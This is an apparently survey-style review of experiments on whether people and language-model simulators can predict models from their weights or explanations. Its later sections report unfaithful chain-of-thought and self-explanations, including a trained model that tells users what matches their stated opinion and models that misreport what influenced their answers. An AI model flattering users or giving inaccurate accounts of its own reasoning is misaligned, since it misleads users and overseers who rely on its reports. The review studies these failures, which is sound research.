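Layout can matter as much as content. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) compared ordinary rules with versions that put each feature in the same position across rules. For one task, people took over 40 seconds on average with ordinary rules and under 30 seconds with aligned ones, and accuracy was close to 100% in both cases. Measuring total size or the number of operations would not capture that difference.

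### Easier to simulate, but no better for catching errors

Does being able to simulate a model help people use it? Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 participants, who predicted apartment prices in New York City with the help of a linear model. The simpler version used two features:

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \cdot \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \cdot \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

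The other version added six features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. One prediction takes 4 operations with two features and 16 with eight, by the count used above. Some participants saw the weights and others saw a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

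In the first experiment, 1,250 people studied ten apartments and then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group had no model. The gap in dollars between a person's guess and the model's prediction measured how well that person could simulate the model.

People who saw the two-feature model with its weights had the smallest gap, as the researchers had predicted. People who saw all eight weights had the largest gap, even larger than that of people who saw a black box. The researchers had not planned this second comparison, but they found the same result in their next experiment. Perhaps people with a black box estimated from similar apartments, while those with eight weights attempted a sum that was too long for them.

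The last two apartments tested whether people would correct a bad prediction. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model priced it at about $1.5 million because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom and does not use the number of bedrooms. People who saw the weights corrected this price less than people with a black box did. For the other, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups' estimates differed from the model's prediction by similar amounts.

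Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, and found the same pattern. In a third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before learning there was a model, and seeing its weights then made no significant difference to how well they corrected its mistakes.

The researchers considered two explanations. People who simulated the model well may have become anchored to its inflated price, or the weights may have distracted them from the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, left out the simulation step. Seeing the weights still made people worse at correcting the model, so anchoring on their own simulations can't be the whole explanation.

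Half of the participants in that experiment also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, the weights no longer had a significant effect, although the difference was still in the same direction for one of the two odd apartments. This is consistent with distraction, but the warning told people what to look for, so it might have helped even if they had missed the unusual combination for another reason.

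These results are a reason not to treat simulatability as a goal in itself. Someone who simulates the model perfectly for the three-bathroom apartment gets $1,516,000. To see that this is too high, they need their own idea of what such an apartment is worth, which they can't get from the weights. On ordinary apartments, people also followed the simple, visible model no more closely than the eight-feature black box, although they would have done better on average by accepting its predictions.

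Visible weights did help the researchers, who designed the traps by looking at the weight for bathrooms and working out which apartments the model would overprice. The pneumonia researchers had similarly found the asthma problem by reading one term of their model. A simulatable model seems more useful to someone looking for faults in advance than to someone working through one case after another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested only laypeople on one linear model, and they warn that experts, other tasks or other kinds of model might give different results.

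### Choices in designing a test

Lipton requires simulation in "reasonable time" but leaves the limit to the tester. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) told participants to skip any question they couldn't answer in about two minutes. Slack and colleagues let people continue for over half an hour. A network that takes someone 30 minutes to simulate correctly passes the second test but fails the first.

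Time limits also change how people answer. In pilot studies by Lage and colleagues, accuracy was much lower under a time limit because people answered as time ran out rather than risk giving no answer. Scores from a timed test therefore don't distinguish people who misunderstood the model from people who needed more time.

The error margin matters just as much. With a yes-or-no output, people can get most of the calculation wrong and still predict the output correctly. For example, the loan applicant in the first section had a logit of −0.5. Someone who forgets about late payments gets −1.5, which means a default probability of 18% instead of 38%, but still correctly predicts that the model's answer is no. Measuring the gap between the person's prediction and the model's, as the apartment experiments did in dollars, would expose such a mistake. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn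 Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no agreed protocol and uses multiple-choice questions.

Testers must also decide whether people can look at the model while they answer. In *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018), people used patterns from decision trees to sort records into categories. They picked out the top records well when they could see the patterns, but did much worse from memory. So people may be able to simulate a tree only while looking at it, although Murdoch and colleagues want them to do it in their heads.

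People can remember very small models, though. In a pilot for the third apartment experiment, participants with the visible two-feature model made first estimates closer to its predictions before they had seen those predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned the prices per bathroom and per square foot from earlier examples.

Finally, the choice of participants can determine the result. Lage and colleagues kept only 41% of the people they recruited, and they acknowledge that this may have raised accuracy. Their results describe people who can already follow such rules, whereas Slack and colleagues required only a high-school education and an honest attempt. We can't learn much about specialists from either group. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* requires that a biologist be able to step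 through the model, and crowdworkers' answers to questions about aliens' diets are weak evidence of whether a biologist can.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

No direct replication of these three studies seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest design is in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), where participants predict hourly demand for rental bikes with the help of an additive model. Some see a plot for each feature and others see a black box. The experiment tests whether people rely on the model, not whether they can simulate it.

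How much people rely on a model can depend on how it is presented. Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, showed people one model either as logical rules or as a points score. People relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers gave the score non-integer weights, which made it look more complex, people behaved much as they did with the rules. This fits the apartment experiments in suggesting that a form that looks easy to use can make people less careful.

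*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports a study in which 25 people, from novices to experts, answered questions about two kinds of additive model. Everyone began with the new kind, and the researchers did not balance the order or the difficulty of the datasets, so practice or tiredness could explain differences between the two.

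Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, replaced the participants with a language model, GPT-4o. It read a printed description of each model and answered questions such as what the model predicts for a given input or which input would produce a given output. On 157 questions held back from development, GPT-4o answered 69% correctly for ordinary linear regression and 66% for a type of tree with at most eight leaves. Singh and colleagues wanted models that AI agents can read, so a high score on their test is not evidence that a person could simulate the model.

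## Do explanations help people predict an opaque model?

Explanations sometimes help people predict the output of a model too large to work through by hand, but in most controlled experiments the gain has been small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero. People are also poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. Most of these experiments use neural networks, so participants can't carry out the calculation as people did with the small trees and worksheets. Instead, they learn how the model behaves from examples and then predict its output for new inputs.

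### The protocol and its controls

Hase and Bansal, in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, object that forward simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed it is trivial with many post-hoc explanations. One popular method displays the predicted probability as part of the explanation, so participants only have to read it. Hase and Bansal therefore split the test into four phases:

1. Participants study 16 examples, each with its correct label and the model's prediction.
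2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with an explanation of each prediction.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs again, still without explanations of those inputs.

The score is the gain in accuracy from phase 2 to phase 4. Someone who gets 20 of 32 right in phase 2 and 24 in phase 4 has gained 12.5 percentage points.

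Participants don't see explanations of the test inputs because an explanation can give away the answer. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, imagine a heatmap that encodes the predicted class. People shown such heatmaps for the test images would predict every output correctly without learning anything about how the model works.

People need to be tested before they see explanations because they also learn from examples alone. But Colin and colleagues point out that the same people see everything twice, always in the same order, so practice may account for some of the gain. They instead assigned different people to each condition. One group got a sham explanation, a heatmap of visually striking regions computed without using the model. This group would also improve if any heatmap made people pay closer attention.

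Hase and Bansal also required participants to make a prediction for every input. If participants can skip inputs, a method whose explanations apply to only a few easy cases can look better than it is.

### How 80% accuracy can reflect only knowledge of the task

The remaining control is to balance the test inputs between those the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Suppose a model labels 100 movie reviews as positive or negative and gets 80 right, close to the roughly 81% accuracy of Hase and Bansal's review model. A participant who ignores the model and labels every review correctly will match it on those 80 reviews and on none of the other 20. She would score 80% even if she had never seen the model make a prediction.

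A second participant has noticed that the model tends to be fooled by complaints containing a word like "funny". He correctly predicts 68 of the model's 80 right answers and 12 of its 20 errors, so he also scores 80%. In general,

$$\text{accuracy} = r \cdot a + (1 - r) \cdot b$$

where $r$ is the share of test inputs that the model gets right, $a$ is the participant's accuracy on those inputs, and $b$ is the participant's accuracy on the model's errors.

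| Participant | $a$ | $b$ | Score when $r$ = 80% | Score when $r$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the correct label | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Has learned some of the model's habits | 85% | 60% | 80% | 72.5% |

With balanced inputs, the first participant does no better than chance, while the second scores well above it. Balancing also makes gains easier to see. If explanations taught the first participant to predict a quarter of the model's errors, she would gain 5 points on the original reviews and 12.5 points on the balanced ones. A score of 70% on balanced inputs requires predicting at least 40% of the errors, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* shows for language models acting as simulators.

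The drawback is that a balanced score doesn't estimate how often people would predict the model correctly in ordinary use, where errors are rarer.

Researchers can also choose a task that participants can't solve, or hide what the classes mean. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, had a network classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous but labeled the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2", so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about poisonous mushrooms.

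Some studies don't use these controls. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants first classified 20 texts from each dataset themselves, then predicted the model's outputs for the same texts while seeing its explanations. The researchers had chosen texts on which every model was 80% to 90% accurate. A participant could do well just by recognising the topic of a news article, or by reading off which class the explanation favoured.

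### Results for text and tabular data

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and analysed 2,166 responses. One network classified movie reviews, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME fits a small linear model to the network's outputs on slightly altered copies of the input and shows the largest weights.
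- Anchor gives a short rule under which the network nearly always makes the same prediction.
- Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that changes the prediction.
- Prototype shows the stored example that the input most resembles. It comes with its own network, so participants in this group predicted a slightly different model.
- Composite combines the other four.

Participants also took the counterfactual test, in which they predicted outputs for altered inputs, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. Before explanations, average accuracy was 63% for reviews and 71% for income. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw explanations. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two group the same responses by test.

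| Explanation | Reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 (significant) | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 (significant) |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only two of the twenty estimates are significant. Even if explanations never helped, about one in twenty would be significant by chance, and neither of these two would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The experiment doesn't show that explanations are useless either, because the 95% margins of error range from about 8 to 13 points. The estimate of 1.0 for LIME on reviews, for example, is compatible with a gain of 10 points.

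Memory may explain why Prototype helped only in the counterfactual test, where participants saw each explanation next to the input it referred to. In the forward test, they had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, and some said this was difficult.

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's prediction. LIME got the highest average rating for both kinds of data, which is consistent with its accuracy gain on the income data. But Composite had the second-highest rating for income, 5.1, and improved accuracy on that data by only 0.3 points. Prototype had the lowest rating for income, 4.2, although it was the only method with a significant gain in the counterfactual test.

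Individual ratings were no better as a guide. When a participant rated an explanation 5 instead of 4, the chance of a correct counterfactual prediction changed by somewhere between −3 and +5 percentage points, for both reviews and income. Hase and Bansal note that this doesn't prove there is no relationship. But it does mean that asking people whether they understand an explanation is a poor substitute for testing them. People's confidence can also be misleading. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that confidence rose much more than accuracy when people read a language model's explanations of its own answers.

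### Results for images

Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 people online and kept 723 after screening. Each person went through three rounds of five training images followed by seven test images. Participants could look back at the training images during the test, which reduced the role of memory. The researchers tested heatmaps from six attribution methods in three situations.

In the first, a network trained on biased photos told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network separated two families of leaves that laypeople can't tell apart by shape. The third used a standard network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The networks were wrong on half of the dog and fox images, but the researchers did not balance the leaf images this way because they did not expect participants to know botany.

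The table shows average accuracy over the three rounds for five of the eight groups. Saliency maps show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, SmoothGrad averages these maps over noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM uses the activity of the network's later layers to find the regions that support a class.

| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
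| Sham heatmap | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy on huskies and wolves by about 21 points, far more than any method in Hase and Bansal's experiment. A heatmap concentrated on the snow makes that network's bias fairly obvious. SmoothGrad and one other method also produced significant gains there. For leaves, the significant gains came from Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients (proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues). None of the six methods helped with foxes. A method that helped in one situation did not reliably help in another.

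Colin and colleagues suggest that attribution methods show which parts of an image affect the network's output, but not which features of those parts matter. A heatmap may highlight a fox's ears without showing whether the network responds to their width or their pointed tips. Their finding that the methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike supports this explanation. It is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three situations, and the one with foxes differs from the other two in more than how similar the features are.

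### Newer experiments

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm that the benefit depends on the task. Bin Rawshan and colleagues had 340 people predict the outputs of small neural networks with six input features. Participants saw the weights of a linear model that approximated the network, the rules of a decision tree that did the same, or both. Weights helped most for judging wine quality, where the features had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most for mushrooms, where the effects were less linear. People predicted less accurately when they had to recall the rules than when they could read them, but this was not true of weights. This supports the suspicion that memory limited how much some of the explanations helped in 2020.

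In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reused the image protocol with 465 people. Their explanations are boxes around regions of an image. They choose each region by checking that blurring it switches off an internal feature that contributed to the prediction. On huskies and wolves, average accuracy rose from 68% without explanations to 85% with them. Two earlier methods that also look for visual concepts had little or no benefit.

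For otters and beavers, accuracy rose from 89% to 98%. For foxes, it was 84% with the new explanations and 86% without any, so again no method helped. People who saw no explanations predicted the fox classifier much better here than in the earlier study (86% against 60%). Someone who simply recognised each fox would have scored about 50% if the network had been wrong on half the images, so knowledge of the task probably helped much more this time. The experiment also doesn't really test the idea that people need to know *what* the network sees, because participants still saw only boxes.

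*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Participants watched an agent's actions, predicted its next one, read an explanation and then predicted the same action again. When a language model wrote the explanations using the paper's method, the odds of a correct prediction were at least four times as high as with no explanation or with two simpler kinds of explanation. Participants did about as well with these explanations as with ones written by human experts. However, because the second prediction was about the same action, an explanation could have improved it just by stating what the agent would do next.

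### Faithful but useless, or useful but unfaithful

A score for how well an explanation helps people predict a model doesn't also measure how faithful the explanation is. Colin and colleagues give the extreme example of an explanation that lists all of a network's parameters, which is completely faithful but which nobody could use to predict what the network will do.

Shorter explanations can instead fail because they don't cover the input people are asked about. In one of Hase and Bansal's counterfactual items, the network classified a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive, and Anchor gave that word as the condition for the prediction. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes, and the network classified it as negative. Even if Anchor's rule was correct, it covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave participants no information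 about the altered one. After seeing explanations, participants answered this item correctly 7 times out of 13 across all methods.

Colin and colleagues also compared usefulness with a common measure of faithfulness, which is how far the network's score falls when the pixels that a heatmap marks as most important are removed. The methods that did best on this measure were among the least useful to people. Faithfulness may not help people, or the measure may be poor, since its result depends on what replaces the removed pixels.

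Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by controlling how correct the explanations were. In each curve they generated, a peak or valley hidden among random bumps of similar size determined whether a simulated classifier answered A or B. A heatmap marked the location of the peak or valley, but for three of the four groups the researchers shifted it partly off target. The heatmap could stay visible during the test because it didn't show whether the marked feature was a peak or a valley.

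| Share of the heatmap on the right stretch | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 63% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 |

The correctness of the explanations clearly mattered in this task. Participants were significantly less accurate at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, and their accuracy at those two levels was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so it is unclear whether people tolerate small errors. The experiment had no real model and no group without explanations, so it can't show how much a correct heatmap adds to examples alone. But it is better evidence than the earlier correlation because only the heatmap's position varied.

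Even with perfectly placed heatmaps, only 23 of 51 participants got at least 80% of their predictions right, and many others stayed near chance. Participants' own impressions were again unreliable. About 40% of those with the 70% heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their predictions were barely better than chance.

Of the 23 accurate participants, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some may have struggled to put a visual pattern into words. Others may have used a cue that usually appeared with the real one. An unfaithful explanation can be useful in the same way. Suppose a network labels any animal on snow a wolf, but people are told that it responds to pale skies. If nearly all the snowy photos have pale skies, people who believe this explanation will predict the network well on new photos and still be wrong about how it works.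 They would discover the mistake only from a photo with one cue and not the other, such as a husky on snow at sunset.

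## Can a language model's own explanations be used to predict it?

A language model's explanation of one answer can help a simulator predict its answers to related inputs, but the measured benefit ranges from none to fixing about a third of the simulator's errors. Much of this variation comes from which inputs researchers choose. The model can write its explanation after it answers or in step-by-step reasoning beforehand, called a chain of thought. Either kind of explanation may not describe what the model computed, so researchers test whether it at least predicts what the model does on other inputs.

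### The test on one question

The property under test is counterfactual simulatability. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to measure it for free-form explanations in ordinary language. One of their examples shows the steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer. GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork.
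2. The researchers alter the question. The new one asks whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca.
3. A simulator predicts the model's answer to the new question. Anyone who relies on the explanation will predict "yes".
4. The researchers put the new question to the model and compare. GPT-4 answered "no", so the prediction was wrong.

To find out what explanations add, researchers repeat this for many questions and also have the simulator predict from the original question and answer alone. The difference between the two accuracies is the gain:

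$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}$$

Someone who saw only GPT-4's "yes" about the BLT would probably have predicted "yes" about pork belly too. That prediction would be wrong, as would the one made with the explanation, so this question would add nothing to the gain, even though the explanation conflicts with GPT-4's answer about pork belly.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the room for improvement:

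$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 points and the normalised gain is 30%, because the simulator makes 30% fewer errors. A normalised gain of 100% means that explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative value means that they lowered accuracy. Normalisation can make small changes look large, since a rise from 90% to 92% gives the same normalised gain as a rise from 50% to 60%.

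### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues asked simulators whether an explanation, together with common knowledge, logically implies an answer to the altered question. They did not calculate a gain, and they left a question out of the score if the explanation implied no answer to it. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can use them, but the question about pigs and chopsticks is left out if the explanation is "Omnivores can eat meat."

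Let $C$ be the altered questions that the explanation settles, $h(x)$ the simulator's prediction for question $x$, and $o(x)$ the model's answer. The two measures are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{x \in C} \mathbf{1}[h(x) = o(x)]$$

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average of } \alpha(x, x') \text{ over pairs in } C$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ measures how similar two questions are. One version of $\alpha$ divides the number of words that two questions share by the number of different words in both, ignoring common words such as "can".

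Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can. This explanation implies that the model would also answer "yes" for penguins and sparrows. If it answers "no" for penguins and "yes" for sparrows, precision is 50%. The two questions share one word ("fly") out of three, so generality is 0.67. Generality depends on how varied the questions are, not how many there are, so an explanation that implies answers to two unrelated questions can score higher than one that implies answers to ten similar ones.

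On yes-or-no trivia questions that require several facts, precision was 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Precision was similar whether the explanation came before or after the answer. As a check, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%, which shows that the measure can detect very bad explanations.

Chen and colleagues call a precision of about 80% low. The explanations' contribution is hard to judge because nobody made predictions without them. The models answered about 76% of the original trivia questions correctly, so a simulator who knew the right answers and ignored the explanations might have scored nearly as well. The movie-review example in the previous section had the same problem.

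People rated how sound each explanation seemed, and their ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.02, compared with 0.38 between raters). This result doesn't depend on a baseline. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make it more predictable.

### Large gains for model simulators, small ones for people

In January 2026, Hong and Roth added the missing comparison on the same trivia questions. They also tested seven sets of altered questions. Language models wrote three of the sets, much as in the 2023 study. For the other four, the researchers used ideas from pragmatics, the study of how people understand language in context. For example, they might change "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?" or ask whether, if France had a president instead of a king, the president would visit Berlin.

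Twenty-eight students predicted GPT-4's answers, making 100 predictions of each kind without explanations and 100 with them.

| Altered question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity word changed | 82% | 84% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Assumption changed | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
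| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which may be chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. When the new question changed an assumption, people did worse than a coin flip even with the explanation. Their comments suggest this was partly because the explanation often didn't cover the condition that had changed. Persuasive details could also mislead people. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

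The same study reports much larger gains for language models acting as simulators, about 31 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1. But these simulators could decline to guess, which counted as an error, while people always had to choose.

When GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted GPT-4's answers to questions written by GPT-4, seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy from 48% to 81%. Most of that gain came from attempting more questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted 91% of them instead of 57%, while its accuracy on the ones it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%. Attempting more questions at the old accuracy would have raised its score to 77%, which accounts for about 29 of the 33 points. Its predictions also agreed with people's only about 60% of the time, so its gain is not a good estimate of how much the explanations would help people.

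### The positive case: records that differ in one or two features

Mayne and colleagues object to altered questions written by language models. In one example from the 2023 study, a model's explanation compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to show that the hummingbird is heavier. The altered question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Predicting the model's answer requires knowing what weight it would give for a dollar bill, which has little to do with the explanation.

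The researchers used real records instead. For example, a model reads a description of a patient and predicts whether the patient has heart disease. The altered input is another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. They drew 1,000 pairs from each of seven such datasets, covering health, business and ethics. They tested 18 models and used five models as simulators, four of which were also among the 18. The models explained their answers either before or after giving them, in random order.

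Explanations helped simulators predict every model, raising accuracy by 4 to 11 points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalised gain of 35%.

To test how much of this benefit comes from a model's knowledge of itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. Normalised gains fell from 30–36% to 28–33%. The difference was statistically significant for all five model families, and the researchers take it as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of their own decisions. But roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained, so most of what helped the simulators seems to be what any capable model would write about why such a patient might have heart disease.

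Some of the benefit also came from correcting a bias in the simulators. Without explanations, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. Explanations reduced this to 12% to 20%. A convincing argument for the original answer might have this effect even if it gave the wrong reasons, which would help to explain why the swapped explanations worked so well. The two simulators that were most accurate without explanations gained about 5 points, while the other three gained 11 or 12. The difference remains after normalising the gains (about 24% against 33% to 36%).

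The average includes some bad failures. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. For the ten models reported, all five simulators were wrong in 6% to 15% of cases despite seeing the explanation. The explanations may not have caused all of these errors, since the simulators might have been wrong without them too. The moral dilemmas had the lowest normalised gain of the seven datasets, 6%, and explanations from several smaller models made predictions worse.

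Randomness in a model's answers limits how high any score can go. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is not definitive evidence about faithfulness, because a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. Mayne and colleagues ran each input once for their main results, then sampled repeatedly from two models to estimate how well a perfect simulator could do. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect simulator could reach a normalised gain of 78%, while the measured gain was 36%. Randomness therefore accounts for some of the remaining errors, but not most of them.

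### Explanations that reveal facts about a passage

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared models' own explanations with attribution scores put into words. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages, or said that the passage contained no answer. The altered input was another question about the same passage, chosen at random. GPT-5 mini predicted the answer for 1,204 pairs of questions, and a prediction counted as correct only if it matched the model's answer exactly.

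The attribution method altered parts of the passage to find which sentences and words influenced the answer most. The researchers put these into a fixed sentence ("The model mainly relies on ...") or had GPT-4o mini write them up more fluently.

| Explanation shown to the simulator | Gain across the three models, in points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
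| Most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, reworded by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A sentence from the passage helped predict the model's answers more than the model's own after-the-fact explanation did, and making the evidence more fluent removed most of its value. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but one example raises doubts about what it contributed. The altered question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's reasoning about the original question included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of *Western* Medicine. GPT-5 mini then correctly predicted that the model would find no answer. The reasoning nearly gave away the answer to the altered question, presumably because both questions concerned the same office.

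Giving the simulator Llama 3's reasoning raised its accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama 3 and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models. So about three-quarters of the benefit came from information that wasn't specific to Llama 3, such as what the passage does and doesn't mention.

Step-by-step reasoning doesn't have an advantage in every study. In a January study, it did no better than explanations written after the answer. Mayne and colleagues found that raw reasoning from the Qwen 3 models was less helpful than the explanations written for users, perhaps because it was five times as long. Reasoning may be especially useful for questions about a shared passage because it quotes more of the passage.

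### Training models to explain themselves predictably

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used the test to train a model. They rewarded reasoning that let a simulator predict the model's answer to the altered input. When the reasoning failed, the model rewrote it, and they trained the model on versions that passed.

One set of experiments used questions containing a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The altered input was the question without the cue, so the simulator had to judge whether the cue had changed the model's answer. On a logic dataset, simulators caught 12% of the cue-driven answers before the model was trained and 87% afterwards, while wrongly attributing answers to the cue less than 3% of the time. The training does not stop models from following cues. When asked whether it was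 wrong to eat a husband's last donut, a trained model reasoned that people would usually say yes, then said it would answer no to match the user's opinion.

Other experiments used more general changes, such as asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals or replacing "most" with "least". Hase and Potts kept only the altered questions on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the right answer, so that the simulator would need the model's reasoning to predict its answer. Before training, seeing the reasoning raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 1.5 points on two of the four datasets. After training, it raised accuracy by 2.4 points on one of these and 3 on the other. Predictions also improved on the remaining two datasets, but this was because the models' answers had become easier to predict rather than because the reasoning had become more informative.

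The paper summarises these results as improvements of 35 points with cues and 2 points without, but the two figures use different measures. The 35 points are a gain in the geometric mean of two rates, how often the simulator detects a cue that mattered and how often it correctly rules out one that didn't. The 2 points are a gain in accuracy. Suppose a cue matters in 10 of 100 answers and the simulator always predicts that it doesn't. Its accuracy is 90%, but its geometric mean is zero. If training lets it detect 8 of the 10, accuracy rises by 8 points and the geometric mean by 89.

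However, training on one kind of altered input did not help with the other. Training also helped little with cues *against* an answer, where the geometric mean rose from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of one.

### No benefit for unexpected behaviour

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of mistakes and oddities from real conversations. One language model flagged something unexpected in another's responses, then edited the prompt in various ways to find the cause. For instance, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the function's inputs were called "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min".

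A simulator saw the conversation and a proposed edit, and judged whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changed the rate by at most 15. Each rate came from 30 responses, so a single random response could not decide the outcome.

The researchers asked two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to explain their own behavior. The models' explanations did not help any of five simulators, which ranged from the small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers then trained both models on tens of thousands of reports from such investigations. The new explanations helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate.

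Karvonen and colleagues attribute the harm to explanations that were confident, specific and often wrong. A separate test with planted opinions shows how this can happen. The smaller model learned to say that the user's opinion had influenced its answer, but not to recognize when it had. After training, it said so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had influenced its answer and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't, up from 1% in both before training.

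This may also explain why the simulators' strength mattered. If following an explanation leads to the right prediction 65% of the time, following it helps a simulator that would score 55% by itself and hurts one that would score 80%.

The study also found no sign of privileged self-knowledge. A model trained to predict how edits would affect its own behaviour did no better than a different model trained on the same data. This doesn't directly contradict the small advantage found by Mayne and colleagues, who compared written explanations from models without such training.

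### How the altered inputs can decide the result

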